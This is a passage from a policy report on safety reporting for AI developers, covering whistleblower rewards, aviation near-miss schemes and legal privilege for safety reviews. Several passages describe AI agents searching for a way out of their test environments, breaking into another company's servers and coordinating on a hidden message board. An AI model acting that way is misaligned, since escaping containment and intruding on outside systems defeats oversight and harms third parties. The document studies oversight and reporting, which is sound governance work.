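Beri and Baker still recommend anonymous reporting, reasonably arguing that it should reduce the harm people suffer for speaking up. Their data cannot show whether anonymity or protection makes people more willing to report, because everyone in the sample reported. Researchers would also need to study people who saw wrongdoing and stayed silent. Beri and Baker collected some information on silent colleagues but found it too sparse to publish. The sample probably also overstates retaliation, since dismissals are more newsworthy than quiet corrections. Even if the lists were representative, with only four anonymous cases in a sample of 30, the true share of anonymous reports could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 30%.

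### Paying for reports

The US financial regulator, the SEC, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalty their information leads to. If it fined a developer $10 million for lying to investors about its safety tests, the employee who reported the lie could receive $1 million to $3 million. According to Beri and Baker, the programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. The SEC might have recovered some of that money without offering rewards, but Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report.

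In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people. Some awards may have been for earlier tips, so these figures don't give a success rate, but clearly very few tips lead to payment. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that 30 to 50 staff sort the tips, or about 500 to 830 each. False tips do the most harm when they lead to fines, because a company that expects a fine whether or not it obeys the law has less reason to obey it. A reward programme therefore needs enough staff to recognise bad reports.

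Companies worry that rewards will draw reports away from internal channels. An employee who hopes for a share of a fine has a reason to go straight to the regulator, because her employer might fix the problem before anyone imposes a fine. Bypassing the employer could be dangerous in AI. If an unsafe test is planned for that night, a manager could cancel it within minutes, whereas a regulator might take weeks to understand the report.

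The evidence on this objection is indirect, because none of it measures whether people skip the internal channel when an outside reward is on offer. Half of the people in Beri and Baker's sample reported internally first, but few of them could have earned a reward by going elsewhere. Beri and Baker also cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers who named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, even though they had filed fraud lawsuits that entitled them to 15% to 25% of any money recovered. That suggests that the prospect of money doesn't replace moral motives, although the experimental results are mixed.

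AIWI argues that strong official channels have the opposite effect, because companies respond by making their own channels safer and more independent. This is plausible, since a company that wants to hear bad news before the regulator does must give its staff a reason to report internally. But AIWI campaigns for official channels, so it has an interest in the claim. Whether or not AIWI is right, reward rules could reduce the conflict between internal and official channels. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the regulator within, say, 120 days, the regulator could treat her as having come forward on the earlier date, so that she keeps her priority for a reward.

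A share of the fine may not be worth much under current AI law. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a 30% award would be at most $300,000. If the engineer thought there was a one-in-five chance of such a fine, the award would be worth $60,000 to her on average, less than the $75,000 she expects to lose by speaking openly. Beri and Baker suggest paying a higher percentage in AI cases unless the fines are large enough to make this unnecessary. They would keep the award below the fine, because otherwise an employee and her employer could break the law together and split the profit.

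Rewards set as a percentage of a fine also work badly for preventing accidents. A danger that breaks no law leads to no fine, and so to no reward. When there is a fine, it may grow with the harm, so someone who notices a problem early could gain by waiting to report it. A fixed payment for a useful early warning would avoid both problems, but someone would have to fund it and officials would have to decide which warnings deserved it.

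The AI Office pays no rewards. New York's City Council is considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law, according to the Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026).

### Concerns that never leave the company

A company that runs an internal channel investigates itself and decides when to close the case. Suppose the engineer's report goes to the legal department, which compares it with the draft incident report, notes that someone has corrected the network rule and closes the file. If the company sends her monthly updates and includes the case in the quarterly briefing, it may well have complied with SB 53, even though the other company still doesn't know that an agent entered its system.

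The act may not require the company to pass her concern on either. LawAI notes that developers have no duty to tell the state about a specific and substantial danger, even one that an employee could report. They must report critical safety incidents, but the intrusion may not count as one. The Attorney General's yearly summary won't include the closed file, since it covers only reports that reached that office.

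In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the first reports went to someone outside the organisation, but at least 83% of the final reports did. Many people evidently tried internal routes and gave up on them. The sample can't show how often internal channels fail, though, because it consists of well-known whistleblowers, and people whose concerns are fixed quickly rarely become well known.

The most urgent safeguard is to preserve the evidence. A report should automatically stop the deletion of the records it mentions, before anyone decides whether it has merit. This requires little more than storage, and the records also protect the company if the report turns out to be wrong.

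The person who receives reports should also be independent of the teams and executives the reports might concern. A developer could appoint an outside firm, or a director who doesn't work for the company day to day. American aviation goes further and sends near-miss reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. An outsider will need more help to understand a technical report, and must get that help without showing the text to anyone who might recognise its author. The company should also forbid attempts to identify anonymous reporters, and should discipline managers who try.

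Whoever investigates a concern shouldn't be able to close it alone. The company could require written reasons for closing a case, send them to the reporter and let her appeal to a board committee. An outside evaluator could then check a random sample of closed cases. If a company closes 50 cases in a year, five of them wrongly, an evaluator who reads ten at random has a 69% chance of seeing at least one of the five. Reading all 50 would be better, but more people would see more of the reports.

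Lawmakers could also require developers to notify a regulator of any serious concern still open after 30 days. On its own, a deadline would encourage companies to close difficult cases prematurely or label them minor, so it would work best alongside the outside checks. Regulators could collect the number of concerns each company received and the number it closed without action, but they would have to publish these in broad ranges. If a company received only two reports in a year, an exact count might confirm a manager's suspicion that an employee had made one.

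SB 53 already lets safety staff go to the Attorney General without trying the internal channel first, or at any time after using it. The engineer's deadline depends on when the logs will be deleted. If she reported within a few days of the test and the second monthly update does not confirm that the company has saved the logs, she has less than a month to persuade someone outside the company to ask for them.

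## Confidential near-miss reporting with limited immunity

An American pilot who descends too early can report the mistake to NASA, which has no power to punish her. NASA removes her name and passes on what happened. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and can fine pilots or suspend their licences, pays for the scheme but normally doesn't learn who wrote a report. This arrangement, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has run since April 1976. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), it has received more than 2.3 million reports, and railways, healthcare and firefighting have set up their own schemes. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) includes aviation safety reporting among existing regimes that could offer lessons for governing AI.

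### What happens to a pilot's report

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and descends 1,000 feet below her assigned altitude, but lands safely. In its circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA invites her to send NASA an account of the event. The form has a strip for her name and contact details.

NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident, legally defined as an event such as a mid-air collision, a serious injury or substantial damage. If it does, NASA forwards the report with the reporter's name. Crimes go to the Justice Department and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them. NASA also informs the FAA of both. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, written while he directed the scheme, Reynard explains that his staff could not put themselves above the law by withholding such reports.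 They did tell the reporters involved that their confidentiality and immunity had been lost.

The early descent was neither a crime nor an accident, so an analyst reads the report and may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to her as a receipt and keeps no copy, so it would have no name to give if her employer or a court later asked who wrote the report. The analysts also delete the names of airlines and of anyone else she mentioned. They replace the airport's name with "ZZZ", according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The FAA states that NASA has never breached the scheme's confidentiality.

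A federal regulation, section 91.25 of title 14, forbids the FAA to use the report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA can still use evidence from elsewhere. If an air traffic controller saw the descent on radar and told the FAA, it could investigate and formally find that the pilot had broken a rule. It would then waive the fine or suspension if four conditions held:

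- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The event involved no crime or accident and did not reveal that she was unqualified or incompetent to fly.
- The FAA had not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She could prove that she had reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is her proof. The finding stays on her record, so she could not use the waiver again for five years, but she could still send reports.

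The regulator therefore cannot use the report, and the pilot escapes the penalty, but the radar recording can still be used as evidence. The scheme also resolves Arlen and Kraakman's doubt about use restrictions, because officials never see a report that identifies anyone.

The protection is narrower than pilots might assume. The regulation restricts only the FAA, so an airline or an injured passenger who somehow obtained the report could use it without breaking the regulation. The waiver is a policy in a circular, which the FAA could change more easily than a regulation, as it did in 1979.

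### Why the FAA stopped collecting the reports

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots. According to NASA's *ASRS*, TWA received no warning because airlines had no way to share such reports with each other. Linda Connell, who later ran NASA's reporting scheme, told AOPA that United had also informed the FAA, which said it did not know what to do with the information.

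The FAA opened its own reporting programme in April 1975. If anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the FAA would waive discipline for everyone involved, except in cases of crime, accident, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975) explained that people might otherwise keep quiet to protect others. But the reports went to the FAA, which promised anonymity only "to the fullest extent permitted by law" and only to people who requested it in writing.

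According to Connell, the programme received no reports in its first six months. Pilots distrusted the FAA. According to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), many had contributed to an earlier FAA study of near collisions and believed that the agency had manipulated or omitted their data. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports.

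The FAA then asked NASA to collect the reports and kept the waiver much as it was. Within three years NASA had received about 16,000 reports, more than 5,000 a year, when the scheme's designers had expected 2,000 a year. Because the FAA offered a similar waiver under both schemes, this is unusually good evidence that immunity alone does not produce reports. It does not show how much of the difference came from changing the recipient, because other things changed too. NASA returned the identity strips, and the pilots' organisations, which had mostly opposed the first programme, recommended the second to their members after the FAA agreed to remove airlines and aircraft models from the data.

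### What the waiver cost the regulator

Under the 1976 rules, one report could still protect everyone involved in an incident. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver while keeping reports confidential. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," he argued. He said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but immunity had blocked another 116, about a quarter of the total. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

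Bond's critics replied that the FAA had caused much of the damage itself. At the time, it had 45 days to ask NASA whether anyone had reported an incident, and if it did not ask in time, the waiver applied. Congressman John Burton calculated that missed deadlines accounted for about 28% of the cases, and weaknesses in the FAA's equipment or procedures for another 40%. In one 1978 sample, 175 reports matched FAA enquiries, and 21 of these concerned deliberate acts or other matters that the waiver did not cover. FAA staff had dropped those cases too, apparently because they did not know the rules.

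Supporters of the waiver also pointed out that only about 3% of reports matched an FAA enforcement enquiry. The other 97% could still have described violations, because the FAA would have had no reason to ask about a violation that nobody else had noticed. Eisenbraun was therefore wrong to infer that they did not. Connell later estimated that about 42% of reports involve no infraction, so violations are probably common among the rest. If the FAA would never have discovered these violations, forgiving them does little to weaken deterrence.

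The two sides compromised. Since July 1979, only the person who files has received the waiver, and she must prove she filed on time. The FAA also continues its investigation and can record a violation instead of closing the case. Reynard thought the broader waiver would eventually have led to the end of both the waiver and the scheme. He considered the ban on using reports essential, but could imagine the scheme succeeding without the waiver.

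Reporting grew after the change. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) put the volume at about 32,000 reports a year, and NASA now receives more than 10,000 in most months. So a large scheme evidently did not need the broad waiver. But the counts exaggerate any growth in candour, because there are more flights, pilots can file online, and airlines can forward copies of reports that staff made to their internal programmes.

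### Airline programmes and the European rules

Many American airlines run an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which staff report to their employer. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a committee of airline, union and FAA representatives decides whether to accept each report. If the members accept it unanimously, the FAA generally takes no action against the reporter, and the committee usually works out how to prevent a repeat. If they reject it, the reporter may face enforcement.

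These committees can fix a problem at one airline faster than NASA can, because they include people who can change procedures. But NASA warns that staff may withhold information when their employer might be liable, and that airlines may suppress embarrassing findings. It also warns that other airlines learn nothing unless the employer shares its reports, which is why United's warning did not reach TWA.

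Federal law encourages airlines to share safety data by keeping it from the public. Section 44735 of title 49 of the US Code forbids the FAA to release reports from these programmes, or data from several other voluntary safety programmes, in response to public-records requests. The ban does not apply once the FAA has removed anything likely to identify the people or companies that supplied the information. The section is only a public-records exemption, so it does not give airlines immunity or make their own copies secret. The drawback is that passengers and journalists cannot use records requests to compare airlines by name.

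EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, engineers and others to report listed types of dangerous event within 72 hours, and their organisations then have 72 hours to inform the authority. The organisations and the authority must also accept voluntary reports of other events. Member states must not bring proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent breach that they know about only because someone reported it, although national criminal law still applies. Employers may not punish staff on the basis of a report. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or a serious and obvious disregard of risk that causes foreseeable harm or severely compromises safety.

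The European rules improve on the American scheme in two ways. People who have a duty to report can tell resentful colleagues that the rules require it, and the rules protect reporters from their employers as well as the state. The regulation also requires organisations to analyse safety risks and normally to send the authority their final results within three months. However, people can comply with a duty to report while writing very little. Reynard raised this objection to mandatory schemes in general, arguing that they may collect more reports but that volunteers explain more.

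### Evidence that reporting makes transport safer

Reports to NASA have led to many changes. They prompted alerts about a dangerously slick runway, out-of-date charts and a solar power plant in California whose mirrors dazzled pilots. They also contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans distractions during critical parts of a flight. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports. Reports that don't lead to an alert can still be useful, because several that seem trivial may together reveal a pattern. Reynard wrote that his staff had given up trying to say which reports were trivial.

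None of this shows how many accidents the scheme has prevented, as both Reynard and NASA acknowledge. American airline travel became much safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and collision warnings also improved. The reports cannot measure the trend because they depend on who chooses to write. NASA's analysts are also not allowed to check a report with other people. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of reports enter the database.

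Railways have tested confidential reporting more directly. Under the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, rail workers report to NASA, which removes their names and passes the reports to a team of managers, union members and federal officials at their railroad. Workers normally escape discipline for the slips they report. The Federal Railroad Administration arranged pilots at Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak, and its evaluators combined interviews and surveys with the railroads' safety records. An interim evaluation of one site found that the number of rail cars moved between incidents rose by roughly 30%. This measure accounts for traffic, which matters because a quiet yard has fewer incidents even if it is no safer.

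That result is encouraging, but it comes from a site that volunteered. A railroad willing to let its union and regulator examine its mistakes may have been improving anyway, and other safety work may have been under way at the same time. If the pilot began after an unusually bad period, incidents would probably have fallen without it. Disciplinary cases also fell sharply, but this is poor evidence of safety, because the scheme stops managers from punishing many of the workers who report. A stronger study would introduce the scheme at randomly chosen yards first and compare their serious incidents with those at the other yards.

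### The collision near Washington

In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft near that airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The investigators found that records of these close calls existed before the collision, but the FAA had not acted on them.

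This shows that a country with one of the world's largest reporting schemes can still miss a pattern at a single airport. It does not show that confidential reporting failed to make people candid, since the records were there. The FAA had apparently also not known what to do with United's warning fifty years earlier.

Three senators proposed a remedy in the *Safe Operations of Shared Airspace Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would require the FAA to review traffic near busy airports and search mandatory reports, NASA's reports and airline reports for trends. An independent panel would also examine how the FAA responds to voluntary reports from its own staff. NASA can alert the FAA to a danger, but it does not issue safety recommendations and cannot order anyone to fix the problem. A simpler safeguard than the bill's would be to name an official who must answer each serious alert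 by a fixed date.

### Whether the model would work for AI

The failure that most resembles an aviation near miss is the agents' message board that OpenAI staff noticed in late May 2026. NASA's slogan for uncertain cases is "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!" A scheme that welcomed reports of uncertain cases might have connected the May observation with the security alert of 27 June. But the company could have made that connection itself with an internal database that the right people read.

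Sharing near misses between companies would be harder, partly because there are so few frontier developers. An airline pilot's report can come from any of thousands of similar flights, but a report about an unreleased model with an unusual design might fit only one company, even without its name. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) shows how much detail a useful report may need. It draws on 23 experts to list what investigators should know after an attack on an AI agent, including the agent's permissions, tools, memory, messages and logs. It suggests that the same description could help with incidents that an agent causes. Deleting these details would protect the company but leave little for others to learn from.

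A recipient could partly solve this by keeping the full record private and publishing only the lesson. A lesson such as "Check whether test agents can write to your package store" would help every developer without describing anyone's model. The recipient could also wait until several companies had reported similar problems, though that would delay urgent warnings. Either way, a few people would hold detailed accounts of how safeguards fail at several companies. Pustozerova and colleagues' experts warned of data leaks and attacks on the reporting system, and these accounts would be an obvious target.

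The second difficulty is that AI failures often follow from deliberate decisions. A pilot rarely gains by flying at the wrong altitude, but a developer may gain weeks by testing a model before the test environment is fully isolated. When two OpenAI employees warned about poor monitoring, executives reportedly put the release schedule first. Forgiving such a choice would reduce the company's reason to choose differently next time. The aviation waiver would not cover it anyway, because it applies only to inadvertent violations.

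An incident can also involve both a slip and a decision. An engineer might set a network rule wrongly because her manager cut the time for checking it from a week to a day. An AI reporting scheme should protect the engineer who made the slip without automatically protecting the manager who accepted the risk. The agent's behaviour should not determine who is protected, because an agent may deliberately search for a way out of its test, in the sense that its written reasoning describes the search, even though nobody at the company wanted it to.

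A waiver would also do less for AI staff than for pilots. The FAA can take away a pilot's licence, so its waiver removes a penalty that pilots fear. AI engineers have no such licence and mostly fear their employers. The railway scheme and the European regulation are closer models, because both limit what an employer may do to someone who reports a mistake.

The third difficulty is finding a recipient. NASA was suitable because it understood aviation, had no power to punish pilots and did not depend on airlines for money. Connell thought it important that legislation named NASA, because pilots then knew their reports could not go to another body. METR has the technical knowledge but relies on developers for access, while the European AI Office and state attorneys general can punish companies. The nearest American equivalent of NASA may be the National Institute of Standards and Technology,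 a federal agency that develops technical standards and has tested AI models under voluntary agreements with developers. It does not regulate developers, but Congress would have to prevent other agencies from demanding reports containing identifying details. Congress would also have to pay for secure storage and enough staff to understand the reports.

So far, there is little near-miss reporting in AI to build on. European lawmakers could add a voluntary near-miss channel to the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, and give staff the same protection from employers that Regulation 376/2014 gives in aviation. Companies would still have to report harm, and staff could also report observations like the one in May, which may not involve a breach of law and so may fall outside the whistleblower directive.

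### Exclusions for an AI scheme

In aviation, people who report an accident lose both confidentiality and immunity. This makes some sense when the reporter may have caused the accident. In AI, the reporter will often be someone who read a transcript or noticed an alert, and exposing that person because the event was serious would discourage the most valuable reports. An AI scheme should therefore have separate rules for which protections the company, the person at fault and the reporter lose.

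| Excluded event | Who loses protection | Nearest aviation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to an outsider, or entry into an outsider's system | The company | Accidents |
| A decision to go ahead despite a known and specific danger | The company and whoever made the decision | Deliberate violations |
| A crime | Whoever committed it | Crimes |
| Hiding, altering or deleting evidence | The company, if managers allowed it, and whoever did it | None specific to the scheme |
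| A repeat of the same failure within two years of a warning | The company | Five-year clean record |

Someone who reports her own mistake would keep her protection from dismissal even if the mistake harmed an outsider, unless another exclusion applied. Someone who only witnessed the event would always keep both that protection and her confidentiality. The company could still try to identify her, so the ban on retaliation would have to apply even if the company succeeded.

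The repeat rule is narrower than the FAA's clean-record rule because a developer runs far more tests than a pilot makes flights. If any violation in five years disqualified a company, most developers might soon have no reason to take part. Limiting the rule to repeats of the same failure targets companies that ignore warnings. The warnings would need to be in writing, because otherwise the two sides would argue about what the company knew.

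The exclusion for known dangers is the hardest to apply. Every developer knows that agents sometimes misbehave, so no company would qualify for leniency if general knowledge counted. The test should be whether someone with authority knew about the particular weakness and allowed the work to continue. Companies might respond by keeping bad news from executives. To discourage that, the scheme could treat a company as knowing anything its staff had reported through its official channels.

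Whatever the event, a regulator or an injured firm should still be able to seek the server logs, and filing a report should oblige the company to preserve them. The EU AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a slow attack on an agent may not be recognised in that time.

### The engineer's report under these rules

Suppose such a scheme had existed when the engineer in the hypothetical case read the transcripts, and the developer's network had blocked the agent at the last step. The event would have been a near miss. She could have reported it within ten days, the recipient could have warned other developers about the faulty network rule, and neither her friend nor the company would have faced a penalty for the slip.

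Because the agent actually entered another company's system, the developer would lose its leniency. A regulator could investigate, and the other company could sue. The recipient would have to promptly tell that company when the agent entered and which system it reached, so that the company could check for changes and save its logs. This warning might reveal which developer was responsible, but the other company's need for the facts outweighs the developer's need for confidentiality.

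The friend who set the network rule would keep his job protection if he had made an honest mistake. Under the FAA's current approach, he would have to file his own report to receive a waiver. The 1975 approach suits this case better, because the engineer's reasons for staying silent include fear of harming him. An AI scheme could let her report protect him too, while still excluding anyone who had knowingly ignored the weakness.

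The draft incident report omits the agent's search for a way out, but this would not yet count as hiding evidence because the lawyers are still reviewing the draft. If the company read the transcripts and then sent that version to a regulator, the exclusion should apply to the company and to whoever approved the omission.

The recipient should require the developer to preserve a whole month of test logs, not just one night's, so that the engineer remains one of eight people who could have written the report. If she filed on the tenth day, the recipient would have 80 days to do this before the server deleted the logs she had read.

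## Keeping safety reports out of court

The company whose system the agent entered might find out and sue the developer. Before an American trial, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. The company never sees a privileged report, but it can read one that is only inadmissible. It can't show that report to the jury, but the report may lead it to witnesses and logs that it can use. Inadmissibility therefore hinders the company less than privilege does.

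The usual argument for both kinds of shield is that people won't write frank reports if an opponent can use them in court. Suppose the injured company has lost $15 million, and its chance of winning is 60% with the developer's frank memo on the causes and 40% without it. Writing the memo then adds $3 million to what the developer expects to pay, so its lawyers may advise against it. If no developer would write such a memo without a privilege, the privilege costs injured companies nothing, because they would have no memo either way. But if half of all developers would write one anyway, the privilege costs injured companies an average of $1.5 million each. The cost to injured companies therefore depends on which documents developers would write without any protection.

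### Repairs after an accident

The weakest of these protections in American law covers repairs made after an injury. The current text of Federal Rule of Evidence 407, in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, applies to steps that would have made an earlier injury less likely. Litigants may not use evidence of such steps to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defective product or the need for a warning. A court may still admit the evidence for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or proving that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes that it was.

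If the developer corrects its network rule the morning after the intrusion, the injured company can't present the correction as an admission of fault. But if a manager at the developer testifies that no better isolation was possible, the injured company's lawyers can ask about the correction. They can also use discovery to obtain the record of the change, since Rule 407 limits only what the jury hears.

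The rule covers only steps taken after the harm. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI closed the holes it knew about, and its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July. In a lawsuit over that break-in, a court could therefore hear about the 5 July repairs as evidence of what OpenAI already knew.

Rule 407 doesn't define which steps it covers, and judges have disagreed. Most treat an investigation into the cause as separate from the repair it leads to, so the rule would cover the corrected network setting but not the memo that recommended it.

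Companies may not need this encouragement to fix defects. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the Supreme Court of California reasoned that a mass manufacturer would not risk many more lawsuits by leaving a product defective just because one plaintiff could cite the repair in court. The same is probably true of a developer whose agents run thousands of tests on the same network.

### Official accident reports

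The NTSB, the federal accident board, publishes its findings on air accidents, but section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code forbids litigants to use any part of a report in a lawsuit for damages over a matter the report mentions. This rule keeps the board's view of the cause from deciding the lawsuit. It probably also makes airlines and manufacturers more willing to help with the investigation.

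The bar does not cover the investigators' factual findings. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* (2010) distinguishes the board's accident report, which contains its conclusions and the probable cause, from a factual accident report, which contains the results of an investigator's work. Litigants may use the factual report. Investigators may also testify about the facts they found, but they may not give opinions.

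Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes how a federal court in Washington state excluded a board report and the parts of an expert's statement that drew on it, although the other side argued that factual information from an investigation is admissible. An expert should therefore take the same facts from the investigator's report or the original records.

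Railway law applies a similar rule to reports companies write themselves. People who sue a railway for damages can't use the accident reports it filed with its regulator about the same events, under *49 U.S.C. §20903. Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages*. Congress has set comparable limits on the use of some cyberattack reports.

No American board investigates AI accidents, and METR's report on the Hugging Face incident has no legal protection from use in court because METR is a private organisation. If Congress created a board and kept its conclusions out of court, the injured company could still read those conclusions about the agent's intrusion and use the board's factual report as evidence. But it would have to pay its own expert to explain the cause to a jury. A large company could afford that, but the expense might stop a small one from suing, especially if there was as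 much evidence to examine as the 20 million files and directories that held the message board of OpenAI's agents.

### What people tell the company's lawyers

Even without a special safety statute, a company can keep some of its investigation private through lawyer-client privilege, which protects confidential communication between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The leading case on how the privilege applies to companies is *Upjohn Co. v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1981. Upjohn, a drug company, learned that a foreign subsidiary had paid foreign officials, and its lawyers questioned managers and other staff about the payments. The tax authorities demanded the staff's written answers and the lawyers' interview notes. The court held that the privilege protected what employees had told the lawyers, including employees who were not senior managers.

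The privilege protects the conversation with the lawyer but not the facts discussed in it. If the engineer tells the developer's lawyer that the agent searched for a way out, the injured company can't make her repeat what she told him. But it can ask her whether the agent searched for a way out, and she has to answer truthfully.

People sometimes misread this distinction as giving them a right to the factual parts of a lawyer's notes. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who cited the distinction when she demanded the notes of a lawyer who had investigated her discrimination claim. She could ask witnesses about the facts, but she had no right to the lawyer's record of them.

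The privilege belongs to the company. If the company decides that cooperating with a regulator is worth more than secrecy, it can hand over everything the engineer told its lawyer about her friend's mistake. She can't stop this, so the privilege gives her little reason to be frank.

A related rule protects work product, meaning documents that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. The other side can sometimes obtain the facts in such a document if it badly needs them and can't reasonably get them elsewhere, but rarely the lawyers' thinking.

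Companies have tried to bring ordinary security investigations under this rule by having a lawyer commission them. In July 2019, the bank Capital One discovered that an intruder had taken data on 106 million applicants, according to National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute*. It already had a contract with Mandiant, a security firm, to investigate any breach and write a report. The bank hired a law firm and signed a new agreement for Mandiant to do the same work under the lawyers' direction. When customers sued, the bank refused to hand over Mandiant's report.

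In June 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered Capital One to produce Mandiant's report on its data breach (*In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*). The court asked whether a lawsuit was a real likelihood when Mandiant did the work, and whether Mandiant would have written essentially the same report if nobody had expected a lawsuit. A lawsuit was clearly likely, but the bank couldn't show that the report would have been different without that prospect. Mandiant's old and new contracts described identical services. Its first payment came from a retainer that the bank had originally classed as a "business critical" expense, and the bank later relabelled other payments as legal costs.

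The bank had also sent the report to about fifty employees, four regulators and an accounting firm, according to Willkie (2020), an American law firm. A magistrate judge had counted this against the bank. That gives companies an incentive to send such reports to fewer people, even though employees could use them to fix the company's systems and regulators could use them to protect customers.

Using non-lawyer staff doesn't solve the problem either. *Trap for the Unwary* (Stein, 2016) describes a Kentucky decision holding that neither lawyer-client privilege nor the work-product rule protected records compiled by a hospital's risk manager.

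### Running AI tests through lawyers

AI developers have been advised to use the same methods before anything goes wrong. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out how it fails. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke point out that red-teaming produces extensive records, which an opponent in a lawsuit could use to prove that a developer knew of a flaw. Developers therefore have a reason not to write down what they find.

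One proposal is to separate tests done for legal advice from ordinary ones, as the retailer Target did with its investigations after a data breach. Target ran one investigation for business purposes and another for its lawyers, and a court let it withhold much of the material from the second. An AI developer would ask an outside law firm to direct tests for specific legal risks, such as whether a model copies protected text or discriminates between job applicants. A different team would test general performance. The law firm's contract with any outside testers would describe their work as helping it give legal advice, and only employees who needed the results would see them.

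No court had ruled on whether this works when Eichen and colleagues wrote. It seems most likely to work for tests that answer a real legal question. A test of whether an agent can escape its network is harder to protect, because a developer should run it even if nobody could sue. Under the reasoning in the Capital One case, having a lawyer sign the contract would not change that.

The advice about sharing could make AI less safe. Eichen and colleagues suggest disclosing nothing to regulators, or as little as possible and only in general terms, because giving a regulator part of a privileged report can waive the privilege for the rest. They also suggest showing the results to few people. But OpenAI's leaders handled the July outage without knowing about a message board that some of their colleagues had seen, and limiting results to smaller groups makes that kind of failure more likely. Anthropic's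 arrangement with METR also excludes legally privileged information, so outside evaluators may not see any test that a developer's lawyers oversee.

Eichen and colleagues acknowledge that the facts remain open to questioning. Opposing lawyers can ask employees what a model can do, even if those employees learned it only from a privileged report. But the lawyers need to know what to ask, and if nobody outside the company knows that a test took place, they may never ask the right question.

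### A privilege for self-criticism

The strongest protection covers a safety review even when no lawyer takes part. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge in Washington, D.C. refused to let a dead patient's representative see the minutes of meetings at which hospital staff had reviewed the death. No statute protected the minutes. The judge reasoned that doctors would stop criticising each other's work if their remarks could become evidence in a malpractice suit, and that only exceptional need could justify releasing them.

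Later courts were much less willing to create such privileges. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the US Supreme Court refused to protect the confidential reviews that universities use to decide on tenure, partly because Congress had not created a privilege for them. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to let a cruise line withhold its routine safety reviews from an injured crew member. The court said that companies have many reasons to carry out such reviews and seldom stop because a litigant might read them.

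*Dowling* raises the same issue as the $15 million example, because it concerns documents that companies would write anyway. A developer needs to know how its agents escape for its next test to work, so it will probably run some kind of review even without a privilege. That review may be less frank about who was at fault, and the argument in *Bredice* is most convincing for that part.

Legislatures created protections that judges would not. States passed laws protecting doctors' reviews of their colleagues, and some also protected environmental audits. In 2005 Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act (the Patient Safety Act), which gives medical safety reviews a national privilege.

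### What the Patient Safety Act protects

The Act followed a 1999 Institute of Medicine report, which estimated that preventable errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals. Under the Act, a hospital can choose to send information about errors to a patient safety organisation, a government-listed body that may be independent or part of a larger one. The organisation studies the information and advises the hospital on how to prevent similar errors.

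Congress called the protected material "patient safety work product". The definition, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, covers reports, analyses, data and spoken statements. Under its main test, a hospital must have prepared the material for a patient safety organisation and sent it there, and the material must be capable of improving care. The Act separately protects the organisation's own work and anything that reveals the deliberations of the hospital's reporting system.

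Nobody may obtain protected material through subpoenas, discovery or public-records requests, or use it as evidence in a civil, criminal or disciplinary case. However, a criminal court can admit it if a judge privately finds that it contains evidence of a crime, that it matters to the case, and that the evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere. The material can also be released if the hospital and every other provider it identifies agree. The Act also forbids hospitals to punish staff for reporting in good faith.

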